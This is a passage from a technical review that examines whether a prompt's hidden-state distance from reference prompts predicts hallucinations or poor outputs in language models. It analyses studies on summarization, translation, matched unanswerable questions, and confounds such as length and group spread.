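| Sum of percentiles, output distance | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.422 | 0.318 | 0.352 |

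For translation, adding input distance to perplexity helped a lot over all the test sets and did no harm on familiar text. For summarization, it raised τ from 0.300 to 0.358 over all the sources but lowered it from 0.256 to 0.186 on BBC articles, where distance mostly added noise. A service that rarely receives unfamiliar articles would have done better with perplexity alone.

The combination also lacks the main advantage of a prompt score, which is that the system can decide whether to answer before generating any output. The perplexity in the table is that of the summary or translation, so the system has to generate the text first.

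### What abstention gained

Ren and colleagues then plotted quality against abstention for each score. In summarization, the combined scores gave the best quality at almost every abstention rate. The areas under the curves, which are meaningful only in comparison with one another, were 0.458 for perplexity, 0.466 for input distance, 0.468 for their sum and 0.481 for the regression. When they measured quality by word overlap with a reference summary instead of human ratings, perplexity did better than input distance, 0.221 to 0.214.

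In translation, input distance predicted bad output less well than perplexity until the system abstained on about 65% of the sentences, and better after that. The sum of the two measures' percentiles had an area of 0.647, compared with 0.627 for perplexity and 0.623 for distance. The sum also slightly beat COMET (0.644), a separate neural network trained on human judgements of translations.

The combined score removed Reddit stories and dialogues first and kept nearly all the BBC and CNN articles until the abstention rate passed 30%. In translation, it removed passages from the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles first, and legal text and familiar sentences last.

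Much of the gain in summarization could therefore have come from recognising the source. Dropping every Reddit story and every dialogue, without scoring any of them, would raise the average rating from 2.69 to 3.31 at an abstention rate of 50%. Dropping the CNN and Daily Mail articles too would raise it to 3.49. A distance score needs no list of sources to block, which is useful when unexpected kinds of text arrive. But these curves are weak evidence that a distance score can identify the bad outputs among similar prompts.

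### Matched questions in three chat models

Du's experiment removes the difference in source by pairing each answerable question with an unanswerable one of the same kind. It uses 50 pairs in mathematics, 10 about facts and 30 about Python. One factual pair consists of questions about the currency of Japan and the currency of Atlantis. One Python pair consists of questions about what `max([3, 1, 4, 1, 5])` and `max([])` return. The first returns 5, and the second raises an error instead of returning a value because the list is empty.

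Du tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Du averaged the last-layer hidden states over all tokens and, after centring, measured the cosine distance to the centroid of answerable questions of the same kind.

Du compared the distance with two baselines that need the model's output. For self-consistency, the model answers each question five times, and the score is higher when the answers disagree. The refusal baseline looks in a single answer for words such as "undefined", "cannot" or "TypeError". These are the AUROCs for separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones:

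| Questions | Model | Distance | Self-consistency | Refusal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama | 0.841 | 0.624 | 0.630 |
| Mathematics | Qwen | 0.782 | 0.296 | 0.710 |
| Mathematics | Mistral | 0.826 | 0.524 | 0.730 |
| Facts | Llama | 0.690 | 0.460 | 0.550 |
| Facts | Qwen | 0.660 | 0.000 | 0.750 |
| Facts | Mistral | 0.710 | 0.470 | 0.550 |
| Code | Llama | 0.774 | 0.441 | 0.633 |
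| Code | Qwen | 0.818 | 0.369 | 0.850 |
| Code | Mistral | 0.796 | 0.497 | 0.733 |

For mathematics, distance predicted bad output better than both baselines in all three models. For code, it did so in Llama and Mistral, but in Qwen the refusal words predicted it better, because Qwen's output often includes the name of the error that the code would cause.

The factual AUROCs are imprecise because there were only ten questions on each side. An AUROC of 0.69, for example, has a 95% interval of roughly 0.45 to 0.93, which includes chance (0.5). Permutation tests, which shuffle the labels, found no significant effect (*p* between 0.36 and 0.57). Du argues that the sample was large enough because the effect in mathematics was already significant with ten pairs. That rules out a factual effect as large as the one in mathematics, but the tests could easily have missed a smaller one.

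The self-consistency baseline compares extracted answers as strings, or by shared words for factual questions, and Du points out that grouping answers by meaning could do better. The baseline also measures whether answers agree, while the label records whether the question is answerable. If a model gives the same refusal five times to an unanswerable question, self-consistency correctly treats the response as stable, but the test counts this as a miss. The AUROC of 0.000 for Qwen means that its answers to every answerable factual question disagreed more than its answers to any unanswerable one, so the ranking was completely reversed.

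Refusal words are good evidence that a question has no answer, but an explicit refusal is also evidence that the model did not hallucinate. The baselines might rank quite differently if the label were hallucination rather than whether the question has an answer.

### How much of the gap is arithmetic

Du's centring creates part of the gap between the two groups, as the earlier random-split example showed. That part is easiest to calculate for the code questions, which Du centred separately.

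With *a* and *u* again standing for the average vectors of the answerable and unanswerable questions, the centred averages are *g* = (*a* − *u*)/2 and −*g*. Suppose that every centred vector *v* has a length of about 1, so that its cosine with the centroid is *v*·*g*/‖*g*‖. Averaging over each group gives

$$\overline{\cos}_{\text{ans}}=\frac{g\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert}=\lVert g\rVert,\qquad \overline{\cos}_{\text{unans}}=\frac{-g\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert}=-\lVert g\rVert$$

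The average cosine distances are therefore 1 − ‖*g*‖ and 1 + ‖*g*‖, and the gap between them is

$$2\lVert g\rVert=\lVert a-u\rVert$$

This is the distance between the two group averages, so it can't be negative, even when the labels mean nothing. The two average distances should also add up to about 2, and in Du's code results their sum is between 2.04 and 2.08.

Now suppose that the vectors have nothing to do with the labels or with one another. In thousands of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so all the dot products between different vectors are about 0. With *n* vectors of length 1 in each group,

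$$\lVert a\rVert^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert a_i\rVert^2=\frac1n,\qquad \lVert u\rVert^2=\frac1n,\qquad a\cdot u=0$$

$$\lVert a-u\rVert=\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1n}=\sqrt{\frac2n}$$

The random part of the gap is about √(2/*n*) for *n* pairs, which is 0.26 for 30 pairs and 0.20 for 50. It is as likely to point in the same direction as any real difference between the groups as in the opposite direction, so on average the square of the reported gap equals the square of the real difference plus 2/*n*. Subtracting 2/*n* from the square of the reported gap and taking the square root gives a rough estimate of the real difference.

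| Questions | Model | Reported gap | Chance gap | *p* | Estimated real gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Llama | 0.306 | 0.26 | 0.113 | 0.16 |
| Code | Qwen | 0.414 | 0.26 | 0.008 | 0.32 |
| Code | Mistral | 0.294 | 0.26 | 0.155 | 0.14 |
| Mathematics | Llama | 0.379 | At most 0.20 | < 0.0001 | 0.32 |
| Mathematics | Qwen | 0.390 | At most 0.20 | < 0.0001 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | Mistral | 0.370 | At most 0.20 | < 0.0001 | 0.31 |

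The reported gaps for code and mathematics look alike, yet all the mathematical ones are significant and two of the three code ones are not. The chance gap explains most of this. For Llama and Mistral, the code gap is barely larger than what unrelated vectors would produce. Shuffling the labels gives gaps that vary around the chance value, and 11% of the shuffles for Llama produced a gap at least as large as the real one. In mathematics, the gap is nearly twice the chance value, and none of the shuffles matched it. (With 5,000 shuffles, the result can only support a *p*-value of about 0.0002, not the 0.0001 that Du reports.)

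The chance gap for mathematics is an upper limit because Du centred the 100 mathematical questions together with the 20 factual ones, which pulled the mean slightly towards the factual questions. Subtracting this mean gives both groups of mathematical questions a shared component that points away from the factual ones, which makes their distances more alike. The effect is much stronger for the factual questions, because most of the prompts in the mean were mathematical. The factual questions' average distances were only 0.30 to 0.41, mainly because they were all factual.

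Earlier results from the same paper fit the formula. With the original 20 mathematical pairs, the last-layer gap was 0.44 to 0.48. The chance gap for 20 pairs is 0.32, so the real gap is about 0.31 to 0.36, about the same as with 50 pairs.

The chance gap also inflates the AUROC. If distances in each group are normally distributed with the spread that Du's effect sizes imply, a chance gap of 0.26 on code corresponds to an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76, compared with the reported 0.77 to 0.82. In mathematics, a chance gap of 0.20 would give an AUROC of no more than about 0.70, compared with the reported 0.78 to 0.84. So the signal in mathematics is real but somewhat smaller than it looks, and the signal in code is convincing only for Qwen.

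The matched pairs complicate this estimate. If the two questions in a pair have similar vectors, with a cosine of ρ, then *a*·*u* is about ρ/*n* and the chance gap shrinks to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

With 30 pairs and a within-pair correlation of ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 0.18 standard deviations. A permutation test that shuffles labels freely breaks up the pairs, so it compares the real gap with chance gaps that are too large. Swapping the two labels within each pair would be a fairer test, and it might make the code results for Llama and Mistral significant.

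Du attributes the mixed code results to variation among the questions and estimates that 80 to 100 pairs would settle the matter. With 100 pairs, the chance gap would be only 0.14, but computing the centroid and mean from other questions would remove it.

Besides AUROC, Du reports F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). This requires a threshold, which Du placed halfway between the average distances of the answerable and unanswerable questions. Computing that midpoint takes labelled unanswerable questions, so the F1 values apply only when such questions are available. In mathematics, they range from 0.694 to 0.714, only slightly above the 0.667 that flagging every question would achieve, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, because half the questions are unanswerable.

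### Unanswerable or just oddly worded

Even if the gap is real, it may have causes other than answerability. Du acknowledges that the unanswerable questions may be worded unusually and suggests controlling for perplexity next.

The paper's examples make this a serious possibility. In one pair, the first question is 17 multiplied by 19 and the second is 17 multiplied by "the current number of moons of Jupiter". The second question has twice as many words, and the extra words are about astronomy. Averaging over tokens would move its vector towards factual questions even if nothing in the model reflected the lack of an answer. Astronomers do keep a count of Jupiter's known moons, so it is debatable whether the question is unanswerable. The unanswerable version is longer in three of the six mathematical pairs printed in the paper. Du says that the pairing rules out length as an explanation, but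 doesn't report how well length alone separates the two groups.

In all three models, the same 19 of the 50 unanswerable mathematical questions lay closer to the factual centroid than to the mathematical one. Most were about extreme or infinite objects, such as the last Fibonacci number, and some about unknown quantities. Du takes this agreement as evidence that the distance reflects the structure of the question. Unusual wording would also produce the agreement, since all three models received the same words.

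The results by layer are ambiguous in the same way. On the original 20 pairs, the gap peaked at 0.98 to 1.09, at layer 2 in Llama, layer 4 in Mistral and layer 5 in Qwen, and shrank to less than half of that at the last layer. The unanswerable questions stayed far from the centroid throughout, while the answerable ones moved away from it in later layers. Du suggests that the later layers prepare answerable questions for generation, and that a detector could do better with an early layer.

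These gaps are far too large to be chance. But the signal peaks in early layers, before the model has done much of the processing needed to detect that a problem has no solution, so it could easily come from the words themselves. The choice of words can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was smaller in the input embeddings, before any layer had combined the words. Unusual combinations of words might explain the full gap.

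### What the models did with the questions

The only evidence about hallucination in Du's study comes from 20 unanswerable mathematical questions. One person read and classified the responses from Llama and Qwen. Llama refused 5 questions, partly answered 5 and hallucinated on 10. Qwen refused 7, partly answered 3 and hallucinated on 10. A detector that recognised every unanswerable question would therefore have predicted hallucination correctly only half the time.

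The sample is too small to support Du's conclusion that distance predicts behaviour within each model. Llama refused none of the four questions with a distance above 1.2, but it refused only 5 of the 20 overall, so four questions picked at random would include no refusals 28% of the time. Qwen refused its two farthest questions, one about the largest prime and one asking for the value of π for a square. The same two questions were also the farthest in Llama, which hallucinated on both.

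Du suggests that the models hold the same information about these questions, and that training to follow instructions determines how they use it. Comparing each model with its version from before that training would test this. Whatever the cause, no single distance cutoff could have predicted both models' behaviour on those two questions.

The labels don't cover any answerable questions. Small models also make mistakes on ordinary arithmetic, so an AUROC for hallucination would need labels for both halves of each pair.

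### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have tested prompt distance against hallucination labels on the leading models of 2026. *When the Manifold Bends, the Model Lies?*, a student course project by Cassim, Yun and Perez, comes closest. It covered ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. The students wrote 449 prompts about real facts, invented entities, impossible requests, matters of opinion and obscure details. Three judge models labelled the responses by majority vote, with refusals counted separately from hallucinations.

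Cassim and colleagues used a separate embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector, because the developers of several of the ten models that answered the prompts don't publish hidden states. They measured each prompt's straight-line distance to the average of all 449 prompts. This score therefore measures how unusual a prompt was in the collection, and it's the same for all ten models.

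Contrary to the theory, prompts farther from the average drew slightly fewer hallucinations. In a logistic regression with three other geometric features, the coefficient for distance was −3.62, so a 0.1 increase in distance lowered the odds of hallucination by about 30%. The simple correlation was also negative with each of three embedding models, ranging from −0.046 to −0.116. The report's discussion still describes outlying prompts as the dangerous ones.

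Other figures make the result hard to rely on in either direction. The reported hallucination rate for invented entities is 85.8%. Those prompts make up 120 of the 449, so the overall rate should be at least 23%, but the worst of the ten models hallucinated on only 17.8% of all prompts. The regression also treats 3,680 responses as independent although they came from at most 449 prompts, which makes the *p*-values too small. The prompt's category alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.955, and adding the geometric features raised it only to 0.971.

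Several larger studies look relevant but score responses instead of prompts. In tests by Agnimo and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst of 46 uncertainty scores in 10 of 12 combinations of dataset and model. They computed the scores with the LM-Polygraph software. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) describes how the software calculates the distance for this kind of model, using hidden states averaged over the generated tokens. Agnimo and colleagues also explain the poor results in terms of responses, arguing that a hallucinated response comes from the same model as a sound one, so it need not look unusual. Liu and colleagues' detector also scores responses.

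*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) scores prompts before generation, on 500 mathematics problems, but without a reference set. Its method finds the direction in which a small change to the prompt's input vectors would most change the model's loss on the prompt, and compares that direction with the vectors themselves. The paper reports that hallucinations were more common when the match was weak. On the same problems, the average uncertainty of the model's predictions over the prompt was close to useless as a predictor. The loss on the prompt, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, was often misleading, with hallucinations more common where the loss was lower.

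## Why distance misses hallucinations or ranks prompts backward

Input distance barely predicted which summaries of BBC articles were bad, and Du found no significant effect on factual questions. Small samples may explain part of this, but a prompt can also resemble known prompts and still require information the model lacks, or differ from them and be easy to answer. Differences in length and variety can make bad prompts score as more familiar than good ones.

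### Familiar questions about obscure things

Models hallucinate more about things that text rarely mentions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, counted how often the title of each Wikipedia article occurs across the encyclopedia. They sorted the 5,000 most frequent titles into ten groups by frequency and drew about 100 from each. They then put each name into a question template, such as a request for an introduction to the entity, and had ChatGPT and Llama 2-Chat 7B answer. GPT-4 split the responses into factual statements and judged which were false. (On another set of questions, its verdicts matched those of human annotators between 91.5% and 94.7% of the time, depending on the domain.)

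Both models hallucinated least about the most frequent group, which accounted for over 85% of occurrences. The rates across the ten groups formed three levels and were relatively high for most of the less frequent entities. Even the rarest group came from the 5,000 most frequent titles, so the test didn't include obscure people. Frequency in Wikipedia is also only a stand-in for frequency in a model's training data.

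The questions differed in little except the name, which makes them hard to tell apart with a distance score. Li and colleagues didn't measure distances, but the way a prompt vector is built suggests they would be small. In a prompt that begins "please offer an introduction to" and ends with a name, the first five words have the same hidden states whatever the name is, because later tokens don't affect earlier ones in most current models. If each of those words is one token and the name is two, then five of the seven hidden states in an average over the tokens are the same for every question, and averaging shrinks any difference between the hidden states of two names to two-sevenths of its size.

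The last token's hidden state avoids this dilution if that token comes after the name. But people differ in many ways besides how much information the model stores about them, such as nationality, profession and the spelling of their names, and a distance score combines all these differences. A famous Brazilian chemist may be farther from a reference set of famous Americans than an invented American.

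Some direct evidence suggests that such a score detects broad differences in topic much more easily than finer distinctions. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) averaged the last-layer hidden states over each text's tokens and measured the cosine distance to ten nearby reference texts. With world news as the reference texts, this distance identified sports news with an AUROC of 0.904. With some kinds of banking question as the reference texts, it identified other kinds with an AUROC of only 0.573. With harmless chat messages, the AUROC for identifying toxic ones was 0.302, so toxic messages tended to be closer to the reference texts than other harmless messages were. The tests compared texts of similar length, but none involved hallucinations.

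A possible remedy is to check the entity instead of the whole prompt, by extracting the name and looking up how often it occurs in Wikipedia. Judging by the frequency results, this should predict hallucinations to some extent, but it would miss hallucinations about obscure details of a famous person's life.

### Familiar questions with a tempting wrong answer

Frequent associations in text can also cause hallucinations. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because text so often pairs short distances with walking, even though the person needs to bring the car.

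The main test describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out, and the model has to choose between the two names. On 2,925 such questions, eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong person 2.5% to 37.2% of the time when they had to give only a name. Separate questions checked whether the model knew the relevant facts about each person. Many of the errors remained even when it answered these correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain them all.

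Hu and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which two associations compete. One leads to the tempting answer and the other to the correct one:

$$\frac{P(\text{tempting answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})}\gtrsim\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_c}\cdot\frac{q_s}{q_c}$$

Here π<sub>s</sub> and π<sub>c</sub> are the frequencies of the two associations in the training text, and *q*<sub>s</sub> and *q*<sub>c</sub> are the probabilities that each association produces its answer. Suppose a prompt asks whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Einstein or Fermi. If the association between relativity and Einstein is 50 times as frequent as the one that leads to Fermi, and both are equally likely to produce their answers, then the answer Einstein is about 50 times as likely as Fermi.

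The derivation depends heavily on the assumption that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two associations. This assumption fails for a language model that takes proper account of the word "not". Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the result can fail when a model has learned from training text how the two cues interact. All the configurations answered most of the scientist questions correctly, so the derivation describes how errors can happen rather than what usually happens.

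A second test had 500 everyday choices like the one about the car wash. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Some researchers would call these reasoning errors instead of hallucinations. Nobody measured how far these prompts are from known prompts, but they describe ordinary things in ordinary words, so the distances are probably small. A bigger reference set wouldn't help, since adding more everyday questions would make the distances even smaller.

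### Strange prompts that are easy to answer

If the reference set contains only English questions, a French question gets a high distance score, even if the model's French is excellent. A prompt that includes a pasted table or is written entirely in capitals can also score high. If the model answers such a prompt well, the high score is a false alarm.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often that happens, although it studied models that answer questions about images and didn't use hidden-state distance to define OOD. Two other models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well each photograph matched the name of an object known to be in it. An object counted as OOD if its score was below 0.05 or if some other object's name scored higher. Typical cases are objects in the background and familiar objects in an unusual form. The hard part of the benchmark consists of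 objects that were OOD by both models' scores.

For each object, the researchers asked both whether the image contains it and whether it does not, so a model that always says yes gets half the answers right. GPT-4o was wrong on 34.87% of the hard OOD questions and 8.05% of the ordinary ones. The other nine models were wrong on 31% to 42% of the hard questions and 7% to 15% of the ordinary ones.

A wrong answer about what a picture shows is a false statement, so it fits the usual definition of a hallucination. But Lin and colleagues call it an error and distinguish their benchmark from a hallucination test. They write that OOD data can trigger hallucinations, but not all hallucinations come from a shift in the data.

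GPT-4o's 65.13% accuracy on the strange questions overstates how many were easy, because guessing alone gets 50%. If GPT-4o knew some answers and guessed the rest, it knew about 30% of the answers to the strange questions and 84% of the answers to the ordinary ones.

The figures also show how well a perfect OOD detector would predict errors. Suppose half of all questions are ordinary and half are hard OOD ones, and the detector flags exactly the OOD half. The flagged half would contain 81% of GPT-4o's wrong answers but also 41% of its right ones. For a score with only two values, the AUROC is

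$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(0.81-0.41)=0.70$$

The detector has an AUROC of 1.0 for recognising strange questions but only 0.70 for predicting wrong answers, and about two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. This is probably a favourable case for the detector, because the selection method picks objects that two image models had already failed to match to the picture, and at least two of the tested models use CLIP as their image encoder.

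Familiar items can be harder than unfamiliar ones. Lin and colleagues used an object detector to collect difficult items that they still count as in-distribution. These typically include blurred and partly hidden objects. Five of nine models did worse on them than on hard out-of-distribution items from the same photo collection. LLaVA-NeXT, for instance, correctly answered 57% of the difficult in-distribution questions and 74% of the out-of-distribution ones.

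False alarms of this sort are fairly easy to fix. When a new language or format appears in the traffic, the developer can check a sample of the model's answers and, if they are good, add the new prompts to the reference set. However, a single mean and covariance fitted to the enlarged set may then describe two clusters badly.

### Length mistaken for unfamiliarity

A prompt vector that averages token vectors depends on the number of tokens. If token vectors varied independently around a common mean, the average of 40 of them would have a quarter of the variance of the average of 10. Short prompts would then lie farther from the reference mean than long ones, regardless of content. Real token vectors aren't independent, so the effect can vary in size and even direction.

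Saghir tested how much length contributes to several scores computed from the input alone. One of them, Input-D²H, adapts a method for detecting hallucinated responses. It combines how widely a text's token vectors spread around their average with how much the average of the most-attended tokens moves between layers, and treats low values as anomalous. With normal text messages as the reference set, it detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919. But the spam messages were on average more than twice as long as the normal ones. When Saghir compared equal numbers of both within each range of lengths, the AUROC fell to 0.530.

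On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, the same score fell from 0.836 to 0.455. Other scores held up or improved. One measures how unevenly a text's distance from the reference set changes from layer to layer, and its AUROC on spam rose from 0.528 to 0.805. Text length can therefore hide a useful signal as well as create a false one.

Matching left only 30% of the messages in Saghir's analysis of spam, which used another score, because long normal messages and short spam were both scarce. Any change in AUROC may therefore come partly from which messages remained.

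Matching lengths also doesn't remove differences in style. The harmless prompts and the jailbreaks came from different collections, so a score could separate them by formatting alone. The same risk arises if a researcher takes sound prompts from one benchmark and hallucination-prone ones from another.

A developer could try to correct a live score for length by subtracting the average score of reference prompts of about the same length. This correction needs enough reference prompts at every length, and it would discard a real signal if long prompts cause more hallucinations.

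### When bad prompts are too much alike

Saghir also found a problem that is harder to fix. Even after length matching, a distance score can rank two groups in the wrong order, although the vectors contain enough information to tell them apart.

For this test, Saghir described each text with nine numbers that summarise how the hidden states of the small model Qwen3-0.6B change from layer to layer, including how much they change direction and how their spread across tokens grows or shrinks. Each text's score was its Mahalanobis distance from a reference set of 200 to 250 ordinary texts. On hate speech, the score had an AUROC of 0.444, so hateful tweets tended to score as more familiar than ordinary ones. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples using the same nine numbers had an AUROC of 0.644 on the same tweets. On toxic chat messages, distance had an AUROC of 0.457 and the classifier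 0.656.

The explanation starts from the average squared distance of a group. Let *μ* and Σ be the reference mean and covariance, and *ν* and *C* the mean and covariance of the group being scored. For each vector *v* in the group,

$$v-\mu=(v-\nu)+(\nu-\mu)$$

Putting this into the Mahalanobis formula gives a squared term for each part and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because the deviations *v* − *ν* average to zero over the group. What remains is

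$$\overline{D^2}=(\nu-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu)+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C)$$

The first term is the squared distance from the reference mean to the group's centre. The second is the group's spread, calculated by dividing the group's variance in each direction by the reference set's variance in that direction and adding up the results. The formula doesn't require either group to be Gaussian.

A one-dimensional example shows how the ranking can go wrong. Suppose the reference prompts have mean 0 and variance 1. Five ordinary test prompts lie at −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3, and three bad prompts lie at 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

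| | Ordinary prompts | Bad prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0 | 1 |
| Squared distance to the centre | 0 | 1 |
| Spread | 5.2 | 0.17 |
| Average squared distance | 5.2 | 1.17 |

The centre of the bad prompts is farther away than that of the ordinary prompts, but the bad prompts are so close together that their average squared distance is much smaller. Each bad prompt scores higher than only one ordinary prompt, the one at 0, so 3 of the 15 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.2.

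With many dimensions, a slight difference in spread can outweigh a large displacement. If ordinary prompts have a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, their average squared distance from the reference mean is 4,096. A group with a variance of 0.9 in each dimension has an average squared distance of about 3,686 from its own centre. That centre would have to be about 20 standard deviations from the reference mean for the group to be as far from the mean, on average, as ordinary prompts are.

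Saghir found this pattern in the real data. The table shows how much larger each term was for the anomalous texts than for the ordinary ones, measured on texts not used to choose the nine numbers.

| Anomalous texts | Centre | Spread | Average squared distance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic chat messages | +0.73 | −2.44 | −1.70 | 0.457 |
| Hate speech | +0.38 | −2.08 | −1.69 | 0.444 |
| Toxic news comments | +0.18 | −0.53 | −0.35 | 0.467 |
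| Ironic tweets | +0.27 | −1.75 | −1.48 | 0.435 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.06 | −1.08 | +2.99 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | +9.42 | 0.742 |

In every case, the anomalous group's centre was farther from the reference mean, but where the AUROC was below 0.5, the group's tighter spread outweighed this. The intervals for hate speech, news comments and irony lie entirely below 0.5, while those for toxic chat and jailbreaks include 0.5. Ten further tests on other data showed no clear reversal. Five AUROCs were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive.

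Saghir tested the effect of spread directly by moving the vectors of each anomalous group towards or away from their centre until the group's spread matched that of the ordinary texts. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545 for hate speech and from 0.457 to 0.572 for toxic chat, but fell from 0.742 to 0.636 for spam, whose wide spread had been helping detection. For news comments it rose only to 0.488, because AUROC depends on how individual texts compare, and equal averages don't determine that. This adjustment isn't a remedy, since it requires knowing which texts are anomalous.

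The remedies that need no labels had mixed results. Scaling the centred vectors to unit length raised the AUROC for toxic news comments from 0.467 to 0.521, which is still compatible with chance. Treating a text as anomalous if its distance is either unusually small or unusually large raised the AUROC for news comments from 0.468 to 0.502, but lowered it for spam from 0.831 to 0.691 and for jailbreaks from 0.748 to 0.666. Measuring the distance to the ten nearest reference texts didn't help with irony, where the AUROC was 0.415.

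A developer with a small labelled set can check whether the distance score ranks prompts backward and, if so, reverse it. When Saghir chose the direction this way, the average AUROC on new examples of toxic chat, hate speech, jailbreaks and spam rose from 0.575 to 0.625. But the developer could also use the labels to train a classifier, which did better than the reversed distance on hate speech and toxic chat.

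Saghir's labels were toxicity, spam, jailbreaks and irony, not hallucination, and the models had at most 4 billion parameters. But the formula applies to any vectors, and hallucination-prone prompts could plausibly form a tight group. Questions about invented people or products may have much the same form, while ordinary traffic includes code, letters and arithmetic. This might be why distant prompts drew slightly fewer hallucinations in the student project by Cassim, Yun and Perez. The project also measured distance from an average that included its many prompts about invented entities, and those prompts pulled the average towards them.

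### Distance is not error

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better formula would not solve the problem underlying these failures. A feature-based score measures whether an input's internal vector is far from those of the training examples. No choice of formula makes this the same as measuring whether the input comes from a different distribution.

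Most of their evidence comes from image classifiers. They trained one to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could identify dogs as foreign. The AUROC was 0.537. The classifier hadn't been trained to tell cats from dogs, so its vectors for the two overlapped. For larger classifiers, they trained a linear detector on labelled familiar and foreign images to estimate the best result any distance formula could achieve. Even this detector made mistakes on the harder foreign images.

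This part of the argument is weaker for language models, because training a model to continue all kinds of text encourages it to represent many more distinctions than a classifier with three classes needs. Li and colleagues found that larger models trained on more data separate foreign images somewhat better, although improvement was slow on the hardest test.

Their point about irrelevant dimensions applies more directly. When they used foreign images to choose how many of the main directions of variation to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by an average of more than 10 percentage points. But the directions that worked best for one kind of foreign image made the score worse at detecting others. A developer can't tell which directions to keep without examples of what the score should detect.

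Irrelevant directions can hide a strong signal. Suppose ordinary prompt vectors are Gaussian with a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and bad prompts differ only by a shift of 5 standard deviations in one direction. Distance along that direction alone would separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. But the full squared distance of an ordinary prompt averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 90, and the shift adds only 25, so the AUROC is about 0.58. If a model does represent the fact that a person is unfamiliar, distance could miss that signal in the same way.

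Modelling the familiar prompts more accurately doesn't necessarily help either, because the best point to measure distance from depends on where the foreign prompts are. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and foreign ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a variance of 1. Measuring distance from 0, the true mean of the familiar inputs, gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A point far to the left represents the familiar inputs very poorly, but measuring from it gives 0.92, because inputs farther to the right then always score as more foreign.

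The useful comparison is between a prompt's probability among foreign prompts and its probability among familiar ones. The reference set can be used to estimate only the probability among familiar prompts. Relative Mahalanobis distance estimates the other probability from a background set, which works only to the extent that the foreign prompts resemble that set.

Li and colleagues question whether distance can identify foreign inputs. Predicting hallucinations from distance also assumes that foreign inputs get worse answers, which the OODBench results support only in part. Li and colleagues add that developers often want a model to cope with a change that leaves the right answer the same, such as images from another hospital, instead of flagging it. Similarly, flagging a question in new wording is less useful the better the model handles that wording.

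Flagging distant prompts can be useful even if distance doesn't always mean error, as long as distant prompts go wrong more often in the traffic a system receives. GPT-4o's error rate was more than four times as high on the hard OOD questions as on the ordinary ones, so even a flag with many false alarms would have found most of the model's errors. If the two rates had been equal, a perfect OOD detector would have had an AUROC of 0.5 for predicting errors.

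Distance is most likely to predict errors when the model is narrow and the reference set covers the task it learned. The summarizer trained on BBC articles had never learned to summarize dialogue, so a transcript was both far from the reference set and hard for the model. The difference between a new prompt and the reference set also has to affect what the model needs to know or do. Translating a question into a language the model handles well may move its vector a long way without making the question harder.

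The traffic also has to include prompts from outside the familiar domain. If every prompt is an ordinary question about the same product, differences in distance may mostly reflect wording and length. And the model has to attempt an answer instead of refusing.

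## Distance compared with trained probes and with scores on the response

Prompt distance requires only a set of ordinary prompts and the hidden states that the model computes anyway. Most other predictors require more, such as examples of past failures or the response itself.

| Predictor | Labels of failure | Hidden states | Generated text | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the prompt | Only if the reference set has to contain correctly answered prompts | Yes | No | No |
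| Perplexity of the prompt | No | No | No | No |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | No | No | Only a yes or no | No |
| Probe trained on the prompt | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Concepts active in the prompt | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Perplexity of the response | No | No | Yes | No |
| Agreement among several responses | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Token-level Mahalanobis distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
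| Distance to truthful and hallucinated answers | Yes, but another model can write the examples | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distance to the output layer's decision boundaries | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The labels are data that the developer collects in advance. The other columns show what the system needs for each new prompt.

### Probes trained on the prompt

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, trained an early probe of this kind on Llama 2 7B. They took the hidden state *x* of the prompt's last token and passed it through a small network:

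$$H=W_{\text{down}}\big(W_{\text{up}}x\odot\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\big),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. SiLU(*z*) is close to 0 when *z* is very negative and close to *z* when *z* is large and positive, so the gate controls how much of each entry passes through.

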